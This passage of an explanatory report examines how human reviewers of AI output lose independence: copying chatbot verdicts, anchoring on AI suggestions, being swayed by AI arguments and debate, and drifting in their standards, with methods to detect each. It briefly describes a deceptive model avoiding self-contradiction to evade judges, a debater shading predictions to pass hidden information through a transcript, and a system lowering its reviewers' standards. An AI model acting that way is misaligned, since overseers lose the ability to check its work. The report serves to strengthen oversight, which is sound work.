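The table assumes that the raters' chatbot gives the same answers as the system under review. If the raters use a different model, the panel will overrate the system less, but probably still somewhat, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

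### When raters let a model do the work

How often people copy AI output depends heavily on the task and on where researchers recruit them. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs, a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, then ran it on 46 new ones. It marked 21 (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) at a 98% confidence threshold. It also marked as human all five summaries that keystroke logs showed were typed without pasting, which supports the result. But the sample was small, and the researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model.

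In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people on the online marketplaces Prolific and MTurk a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, and logged typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk of using a language model for at least one written answer. Every participant had an approval rating above 98% from earlier jobs, so a good rating offers little protection against this. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a model.

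*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and coauthors found in 2025 that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using a language model for open-ended questions. This is the share of people who admitted any use, whether once or throughout. The example above takes its 34% from this study, but the study doesn't show that raters copy 34% of their verdicts.

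Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about AI use, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The most experienced noticed them more often (60%), which suggests that others had missed some. Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, but about one in seven kept such responses in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

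These studies mostly concern written text. A "pass" or "fail" verdict takes less effort, so raters may be less tempted to have AI produce it, but AI use is also harder to detect because a one-word answer has no writing style to inspect and doesn't need to be pasted. None of the studies measured what salaried engineers do under deadline. The 2025 figures may also be out of date, since Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that can fill in web forms on their own were widely available. The firm therefore can't rely on a published rate of AI use and will have to test its own reviewers.

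### When the form suggests an answer

Many organizations have a model label data and then ask people to correct the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 410 people to label quotations from community discussions, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Five people labeled each of 200 New York quotations by choosing from 20 themes. Some participants worked without help. Others saw a list of GPT-4's suggestions, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or a form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

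People took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without help. Part of the difference may come from an extra question asking whether the suggestions were useful. The suggestions also made people more confident that they understood the task, but people who saw them did no better on the questions that tested their understanding.

The share of GPT-4's suggested labels chosen by a majority of the five raters rose from 40% when they worked unassisted to between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on how the form presented them. Assuming the raters kept every suggested label they would have chosen anyway, they also accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions that an unassisted panel would have rejected. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The number of quotations labeled with one theme, basing vaccine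 decisions on data, rose from four to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and extra labels, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The open model Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from raters influenced by its own suggestions.

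The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. The task has no answer key, crowdworkers disagreed a lot without help, and some suggestions may have pointed them to themes they had missed. But we can't use labels from a panel that has seen GPT-4's answers to judge how good GPT-4 is. The harm was easier to see in the earlier example, which had reference answers. Raters who saw Claude Sonnet's candidate answers did much worse than unaided raters on the items Sonnet got wrong.

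Suggestions would also undermine the statistical correction described earlier. In the dam example, reviewers who judged 200 answers blind overruled the AI judge on 12 of them, which lowered the pass rate from 90% to 84%. If the form had shown them the judge's verdicts and they had corrected only three of those 12 mistakes, the firm would have reported 88.5%. The margin of error would also have shrunk, from 3.3 to about 1.8 percentage points, because the formula gives a smaller margin when reviewers overrule the judge less often. The firm would have had more confidence in a less accurate estimate, with an interval that excluded the 84% found by blind reviewers.

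### When the system argues for its answer

Reading an argument is more complicated, because the argument can contain information the judge needs. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people judge answers from a system they know is usually right. Each question had two possible answers and covered law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language.

In the experiment with fewer participants, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They first recorded how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

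After the search, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. If the searches had been informative and people had weighed the results fairly, their confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen on average. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Paying some participants an extra $15 for every correct answer did not remove the effect. The research points did not help either, perhaps because experts considered only about 40% of them useful.

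Ten other people answered the same questions with web searches but no AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as the groups with help (73% and 74%). Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among the people who had seen GPT-4's answers, as we would expect if most of them followed those answers. Ten people are too few to say much about averages, but the AI help may have made people's scores more uniform without making people more accurate.

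### Why accuracy is a poor measure of a judge

In the other experiment, 192 people each made a first guess on four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% the chatbot scored alone.

A judge is useful as a check only if she rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Each person had exactly one question on which the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) got that question right. It follows that they accepted about 82% of the chatbot's correct answers. The table compares three judges using J, the measure introduced earlier for automatic checkers, which here is the share of wrong answers rejected minus the share of right answers rejected.

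| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses alone | 55% | 55% | 45% | 0.10 |
| Discusses the question with the chatbot | 71% | 38% | 18% | 0.20 |
| Accepts everything | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The top row is based on the assumption that people's first guesses were equally good on both kinds of question. Recchia and colleagues do not report whether they were. If they were, the discussion made people better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though they became less independent of the chatbot and missed more of its mistakes.

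The 72 conversations show where the gain came from. In 20 of them, the chatbot itself switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. This advantage may not last, because a more capable model might contradict itself less often and a deceptive one could deliberately avoid doing so.

A majority vote among such judges would not restore their lost ability to catch the chatbot's mistakes. If five people each miss 62% of those mistakes, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority misses 72%. The majority's overall accuracy still rises to about 79%, so a firm that looked only at accuracy would think the panel had improved.

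People also do better when they know something the model does not. An earlier study by Bowman and others (2022) found that people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data on factual questions, they found that people who talked to the model for longer were less often right. The participants may simply have relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they did not, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

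### When both sides argue

Half of the 192 people read an argument for each of the two answers before they talked to the chatbot. They moved less toward the chatbot's answer than the others did. They were also right more often when the chatbot was wrong, but that finding came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs replication. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others'.

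The debates run by Carro and colleagues support the same conclusion. Laypeople who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those with a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is the best evidence here that people can read AI arguments and correct themselves, but the debate group started below chance and the other group slightly above it, so the debate group had more room to improve. The reported percentages also imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the difference between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

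Judges who had read one of these debates were right 61% of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. In the experiments with GPT-4's answers, however, confidence rose even when the answer was wrong. The tasks differ in many ways, but it is plausible that reading an opposing argument keeps people from becoming confident too easily.

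AI judges reacted differently from the human judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. When they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. The debate therefore reinforced whichever belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief. Without such instructions, the proprietary models were right at least 84% of the time before any debate, so they had much less room to improve than the human judges. We therefore cannot assume that an AI judge will benefit from debate as people do, but the study doesn't establish that people are generally better at judging debates.

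Discussion among judges can also spread errors. Taking a majority vote of people who had read the debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%. When other groups discussed the debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed at 62% to 63%. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Those who started with the right belief also changed their answer more often than those who started with the wrong one. The firm should therefore collect its judges' verdicts before they talk to each other.

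These results suggest that AI arguments add information when they lead the judge to something she can check without trusting the system, such as a specific page of a report or a contradiction between two claims. If she learns only which answer the system prefers and that it is usually right, her judgment is no longer independent. Adding an opposing debater helps because each side then has a reason to point out what the other omits. If both debaters make the same mistake, though, neither will point it out, and the judge will have to notice it herself.

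### Steering a judge with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about other things. Suppose Alice correctly argues that the spillway can carry the 1954 flood. She could use many true arguments, and she picks the ones that make the dam's builder look careful. The judge may then be too lenient when checking the builder's concrete tests.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study the 2023 debate protocol with random human answers, where Alice loses a challenge only if her predicted probability is off by more than a small tolerance. She can therefore shade all her predictions slightly in one direction without risking a loss. Holland and colleagues show that the transcript then carries information about a matter that is not under debate. The amount of information grows with the square of the shading and can grow in proportion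 to the number of rounds.

Alice would need more than 100,000 claims to convey one bit if the 1/600 tolerance mentioned earlier applied, people were evenly divided on the questions, and the judge saw only the resulting yes-or-no answers. But the protocol is meant for computations with very many steps, so she could make that many claims.

Holland and colleagues propose checking whether Alice's predictions deviate persistently over several rounds, because small deviations that pass one at a time add up and become visible. This check requires more work from the verifier, and it reduces Alice's opportunity to deviate undetected but doesn't eliminate it.

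The result shows that rules against false statements are not enough to keep a judge independent on other questions. A cautious firm would therefore not use someone who has just judged a debate about the spillway as a fresh check on the rest of the same system's report. The result concerns information in a transcript, and no people took part, so it doesn't show that a human judge would notice the signal or change her mind because of it. The next section covers whether exposure to such a debate permanently changes a judge's standards.

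### Getting a verdict before the AI help

The simplest precaution is to record the reviewer's own verdict before she sees anything from a model. Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues did this, and people still moved toward the model's answer. In the one with 192 people, the average probability they gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The system can therefore still influence the second verdict, but the firm has a first verdict made without it, and the difference between the two shows how much the system changed the reviewer's judgment.

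A reviewer's first verdict is worth keeping only if it is reasonably accurate. First guesses in that experiment were right only 55% of the time, because the questions were difficult and people had not looked anything up. This matters less for leaf questions, which a reviewer can answer from the source pages in a few minutes. For harder questions, reviewers need time to do their own research before the form shows the model's answer.

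The alternative is a separate panel that never sees the AI output. Schroeder and colleagues used such a panel to discover that assisted labels had inflated GPT-4's score. The panel can judge only a sample. Suppose a firm randomly assigns 200 answers to reviewers who see the AI judge's verdict and another 200 to reviewers who don't. If the blind group disagrees with the judge on 6% of its answers and the other group on 1.5%, the difference is 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7. The firm can conclude that seeing the verdict makes reviewers more lenient toward the judge. It would need larger groups to detect a smaller effect.

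The same design can test whether arguments help. The firm would take answers whose correctness specialists have already established, show the system's arguments to a random half of the reviewers, and calculate J for each half. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution in *Confirmation Bias*, the published version of their paper, that their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested. A firm with a more elaborate method should therefore test it rather than assume that it fails or works.

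### Keeping the unassisted panel unassisted

Panel members who are meant to work unassisted may still use a chatbot. Asking them not to may help. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. But so few people there used AI without being asked not to that the drop could be due to chance, and with a sample of 50, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers. Velutharambath and colleagues say that a warning may give people the idea of using AI.

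Supervision should work better, since a person in a monitored room without a chatbot has no AI output to copy, but there is little direct evidence for this. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot study with 88 students, telling some to use a language model and others not to. They didn't see students browsing other websites, as online participants often do. However, the pilot was meant to produce examples for detecting AI text, and it didn't measure how much cheating supervision prevents.

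A ban can also make labels worse. In the Skywork project described earlier, annotators produced much more useful labels when they had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. The firm could allow such tools for training labels, log their use, and prohibit them for the smaller set of verdicts that serves as a fresh check.

### Finding copied answers without an answer key

If the firm suspects that reviewers are copying AI output, it can check their verdicts for evidence. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique called peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to those of others. The firm first has a chatbot answer the same questions, then looks for agreement between reviewers that the chatbot's answers cannot explain.

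Suppose two honest reviewers each fail 10% of the answers that the chatbot passes, and both fail the same answer 6% of the time, when chance alone would give 1%. Their verdicts match 92% of the time on the same answer, but only 82% of the time when one reviewer's verdict on one answer is compared with the other's verdict on a different answer. The score is the difference, 0.10. A reviewer who copies the chatbot passes every answer in this group, so she matches an honest colleague 90% of the time in both comparisons and scores zero. Plain agreement would hardly distinguish her from an honest reviewer (90% versus 92%), and if several people copied the chatbot, they would agree with each other perfectly.

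The method can catch every form of cheating only if the firm's chatbot's answers account for all of the overlap between copied answers and the truth, and between one copied answer and another. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models and found that it generally does not hold. A weaker condition did hold when the firm used the same model as the cheaters. After accounting for the chatbot's answers, two people's answers had more in common than a person's and a model's, or those from two runs of the model. This is enough to catch people who copy or guess on some items and work honestly on the rest, but not someone who reads the question and then blends her own opinion with the chatbot's, as a reviewer does when a suggested verdict or an argument has swayed her.

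Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels of offensive comments and of preferences between chatbot answers, after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. In four labeling tasks, the method scored a randomly chosen honest worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85% to 94% of the time. On the preference labels, the figure was 85%, compared with 70% for the best older method. Older methods often did better than this one when nobody copied from a model.

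These results may be somewhat inaccurate, because the researchers had to treat all the original workers as honest. They also had many answers from each person, 73 on average in one dataset and about 180 in the other. The method relies on people noticing something that the model does not, so it should weaken as models come closer to human judgment.

Even 85% is too low to justify accusing anyone. Suppose that 15 of 100 reviewers copy and that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would flag about 12 of the copiers along with 20 honest reviewers. The firm should use the scores to decide whose work to examine more closely.

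The firm can also set traps for reviewers who copy AI verdicts. Xu and Malkin recommend including questions aimed at AI, and the firm's past disputes can supply some. It could collect 20 answers that popular chatbots wrongly pass and that specialists have shown to be faulty, then mix them into the ordinary work. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of faults should catch about 16. One who always copies will catch none, and one who copies a third of the time will catch about 11. With only 20 traps per person, an honest reviewer can sometimes score as low as an occasional copier, but the total for a panel of five (80 against 53 out of 100) would separate an honest panel from one that copies a third of its verdicts. The firm will have to replace the traps whenever a new chatbot can detect the faults in them.

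## Detecting and correcting drift in the overseers

A reviewer can work alone, never open a chatbot, catch all 20 traps, and still change her mind about what counts as a fault. In January she might pass a flood estimate that leaves out one year, as long as the report explains why, but fail the same estimate in June. This is drift, and it needs a different remedy from contamination. If an AI suggestion swayed her verdict on one answer, the firm can have someone else judge that answer blind. That doesn't correct drift, because her changed standard also affects her blind verdicts and will affect the ones she gives next month.

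Drift can also be an improvement. She may have learned in April that engineers can reconstruct the missing year from a neighboring gauge. In that case her June verdict is better, and pulling her back to the January standard would do harm. The firm therefore has to find out whether her standard moved and, if so, whether the new one is better.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Shankar and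 colleagues call these changes criteria drift.

Reviewers who add a criterion after discovering a new fault seem to be learning. Relaxing a criterion because the model often fails it may be sensible for tweets, but in dam reports it could mean that reviewers are getting used to bad work. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs people see. Their sessions were too short to test this, and some participants stopped after ten grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) applies the finding in a tool that helps people derive scoring rules from examples instead of stating them in advance.

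Reviewers' standards can also shift because the system gets better. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) describes work by Levari and others, who found that people widen a category when its members become rare, even when warned or paid not to. If faulty answers fell from 16% to 2%, reviewers might start to fail answers they used to pass, which would make the system's progress look smaller than it was.

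The effect can also run the other way. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people typically become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but feedback on their accuracy can influence the direction of the effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more willing to, though the difference between the groups was only just significant. The firm therefore can't correct for the effect with a formula and has to measure it in its own reviewers.

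An oversight system can't rely on overseers to report their own drift. Zamaraeva and a colleague labeled uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, and one of them felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on. But when 80 early items were repeated unannounced, that annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The other annotator found 5.6% of the uses in recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. Only two of that annotator's repeated items changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which is too few to show whether the standard had moved. Overall, the two annotators changed 24% and 16% of their repeated labels, so frequent changes are not by themselves a sign of drift.

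### Working with a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the first, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified groups as sad 65% of the time.

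The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Its bias stayed at three points when it was trained on accurate labels with the same three-point lean, but when the labels were random apart from that lean, it answered "sad" every time, because guessing the more common label was the best it could do. A reward model trained on inconsistent reviewers could exaggerate a slight shared bias in the same way.

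Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. On their own, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their answer before seeing the network's. These first answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last, though participants could not have been copying the network's answers to the same faces. Recording a reviewer's verdict before she sees the AI's, as the previous section recommends, therefore keeps the AI's answer to that question from influencing her verdict, but its earlier answers can still shift her standard.

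Fifty people who saw other people's answers showed no significant drift. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person drifted less, reaching 55.3% in the last block.

In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, their own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. Fifty others who worked only with that algorithm shifted by about five points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so people can evidently learn a better standard from an AI as well as a worse one. They underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

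In a third experiment, 100 people picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, and 38.2% afterwards. White men appeared in 85% of the images. The effect persisted after the images were gone, but Glickman and Sharot leave open for how long. These were quick judgments by laypeople, and an engineer with the source pages open may be harder to influence.

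### Drift over months of work

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over seven batches. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart.

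Abdulmumin and colleagues regard this time gap as the main predictor of disagreement. But students who label the same tweet within a minute of each other may be sitting together, and the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines. We also can't tell from the falling agreement whose standard moved or in which direction. If all three had become stricter together, agreement might not have fallen.

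Some changes in an overseer's accuracy last only an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labeled 200 images in one session. They were right 94.9% of the time on average, but some people's accuracy changed considerably during the session. One person improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. If tiredness caused the decline, that person needs a break rather than a new guideline.

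Exam scorers face the same problem. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, define rater drift as a change in how raters interpret and apply the scoring criteria, and describe calibration as one way to control it. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable across administrations of a test. Scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter, while essay scoring became slightly stricter or moderately more lenient, depending on the quality being scored. The total effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

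The company's business is scoring exams, so it has a commercial interest in this result, though the study appeared in an academic journal. A test score also combines many judgments, so drifts in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas the verdict on a dam may depend on one answer. The firm should probably expect the most drift where its criteria are loosest, such as in judging whether a safety margin is adequate.

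### Judging the same items again

Anchor items are answers that reviewers judge again at intervals. The answers stay the same, so a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the reviewers.

1. Choose the anchors at random from answers that people have judged blind. Save each verdict with its reasons. Add a separate group of answers whose correctness a test, a later outcome or a specialist panel has established. Keep all of these out of training data and out of the examples in the guidelines.

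2. Hide them among new items, in the same format and at different points in a session. Repeat them every few months, and also after a training round that changes the system's style of answer.

3. Overlap old and new reviewers. Before someone leaves, have her and her successor judge the same new items for a few weeks. Otherwise a change of staff will look like a change of standard.

4. Number and date every version of the guidelines, and record the version with each verdict. *PrionNER* (2026), a project that labeled medical papers, changed its rules along the way. For example, "brain" did not count as an anatomical location at first but did later. The team had not frozen each annotator's early labels, so it could not report a formal comparison between the annotators. Also record what each reviewer had seen beforehand, since preference datasets, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference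 Data* (2026), often include timestamps but not that.

5. Run the AI judge on the same anchors. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses a fixed set with human labels to find out whether a falling score comes from the system or from an AI judge that its provider has silently changed. When he replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method blamed the judge in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120.

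Li's human labels never change, so his method cannot detect drift in people. Adding repeated human verdicts to his test separates more of the possible causes.

| What the firm sees on new answers | Reviewers on the anchors | AI judge on the anchors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass fewer | No change | No change | The system got worse, or its questions got harder |
| People pass fewer | Stricter | No change | The reviewers' standard moved |
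| Only the AI judge passes fewer | No change | Stricter | The AI judge changed |
| Both pass fewer | Stricter | Stricter | The reviewers moved, and developers may have retrained the judge on their verdicts |

### Is a ten-point fall real?

Suppose reviewers passed 80% of the anchors the first time and 70% the second. Only the anchors whose verdict changed give evidence about drift. If the standard has not moved, a change from pass to fail is as likely as the reverse. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split between the two kinds of change at least as uneven as the one observed.

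| Anchor items | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Fall in pass rate | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 3 | 10 points | 12.7 points | 0.23 |
| 200 | 32 | 12 | 10 points | 6.4 points | 0.0037 |

With 50 anchors, chance would produce a split this uneven almost 25% of the time, compared with less than 0.4% of the time with 200. If 22% of verdicts change, as in this example, the firm needs about 170 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drift, and about 690 for a five-point one.

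Reviewing 200 anchors at ten minutes each takes 33 hours per round. Four reviewers could each do 50, which would reveal a shift they all share. But if two became stricter and two more lenient, the changes could cancel out, and 50 items are too few to judge any one reviewer well.

Choosing 100 passed and 100 failed answers as anchors, to make up for the scarcity of failures, can make reviewers appear to drift when their standard hasn't changed. In the earlier example, 90% of the answers are right and reviewers err 8% of the time, so about 44% of the answers they failed are actually good. If the same reviewers judge the 200 anchors again by the same standard, and their errors are independent of those they made the first time, about 45 of the failures become passes and only nine of the passes become failures. The pass rate rises from 50% to 68%.

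In large simulations of exam scoring, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that the usual paired test raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of each score, but worked well when the sample matched the original mix. Their solution uses second scores from the time of the original scoring. Among papers that the first rater failed, it compares how many a second rater passed then with how many raters pass now. Another option is to reweight the results to the original mix. This gives the right averages, according to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), but does not guarantee that the usual significance tests remain valid.

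Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by twelve gives a stricter significance threshold of 0.0042, which the result with 200 anchors only just meets. In Li's experiments, a common test rerun after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

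Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with $1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, no matter how often someone checks.

### When anchors stop working

Reviewers may remember the anchors and repeat their old verdicts to be consistent. One developer in the study by Shankar and colleagues twice gave a bad grade only to match earlier grades. If reviewers do this for half of the 200 anchors, the 32 and 12 changes shrink to about 16 and 6, and the measured drift falls from ten points to five, with a p-value of 0.052.

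Replacing all the anchors every round avoids this, but the firm must then add up the changes from one round to the next, and the errors add up too. After four rounds, the margin grows from 6.4 to about 13 points. A better plan is to judge 600 items at the start and bring back a different 200 each year. Each year's judgments are then compared directly with the original standard, and no reviewer sees an anchor more than twice. But the plan lasts only three years and needs more work at the start.

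A fixed anchor set preserves old mistakes. If the original reviewers used an outdated formula, a reviewer who has since learned the right one will seem to have drifted, and calibrating her against the anchors will teach her the mistake again. Old anchors also can't test reviewers' criteria for faults the early system never produced.

To find out which standard is better, the firm can ask specialists who have not worked with the system to judge the 44 anchors whose verdicts changed. The specialists should not know which verdict is newer. The other anchors are unnecessary because they count equally for or against both standards. If the specialists side with the new verdict on 33 of the 44, the reviewers have probably improved. If the specialists side with the old verdict on 33, the drift is probably harmful.

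The specialists may share the reviewers' mistakes, so the anchors with independently established answers provide a useful second test. Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for this test. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

### Relabel, reweight or accept the new standard

**Relabeling** means judging old items again. It makes sense when the new standard is clearly better and the old verdicts still matter, for example because a reward model trains on them. Rejudging 1,000 old answers would take about 167 hours, but the firm may need to redo only the kind of question on which the standard moved. If the new standard is worse, the firm should instead relabel the verdicts made since the last round in which the anchors showed no drift. People who have had little contact with the system should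 do this work. In either case, the firm should keep the old labels on file.

**Reweighting** leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the totals. In the example, 32 of 160 old passes became failures (20%), and 12 of 40 old failures became passes (30%). An old report with a 90% pass rate would therefore score

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%

by the new standard, with a margin of almost six points. This needs no new verdicts, so it suits a firm that only wants to compare this year's figures with last year's. But it assumes that verdicts on that report would change at the same rates as those on the anchors, and it can't say which of the old passes were wrong. It is therefore of little use for correcting individual training labels. Giving all the old labels less weight in training would reduce their influence, but would also discard many that are still right.

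**Accepting the new standard** means starting a new series of results and no longer comparing them directly with the old ones. Donoghue and Sgammato explain that exam programs do something similar when a question's scoring has drifted, either treating it as a different question or dropping it. This is the natural choice when the firm has deliberately changed its policy or when reviewers now look for a previously unknown fault. This takes little effort, but the firm can no longer tell from the scores whether its system has improved since the old series.

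Accepting the new standard is dangerous when the reviewers picked it up from the system. If its output has led them to tolerate its mistakes, the system would be judged by a standard it had itself lowered, and later reward models would learn that standard. If veteran reviewers have become more lenient and trained newcomers have not, the firm should suspect that the system caused the change and keep the old standard until specialists have judged the disputed answers.
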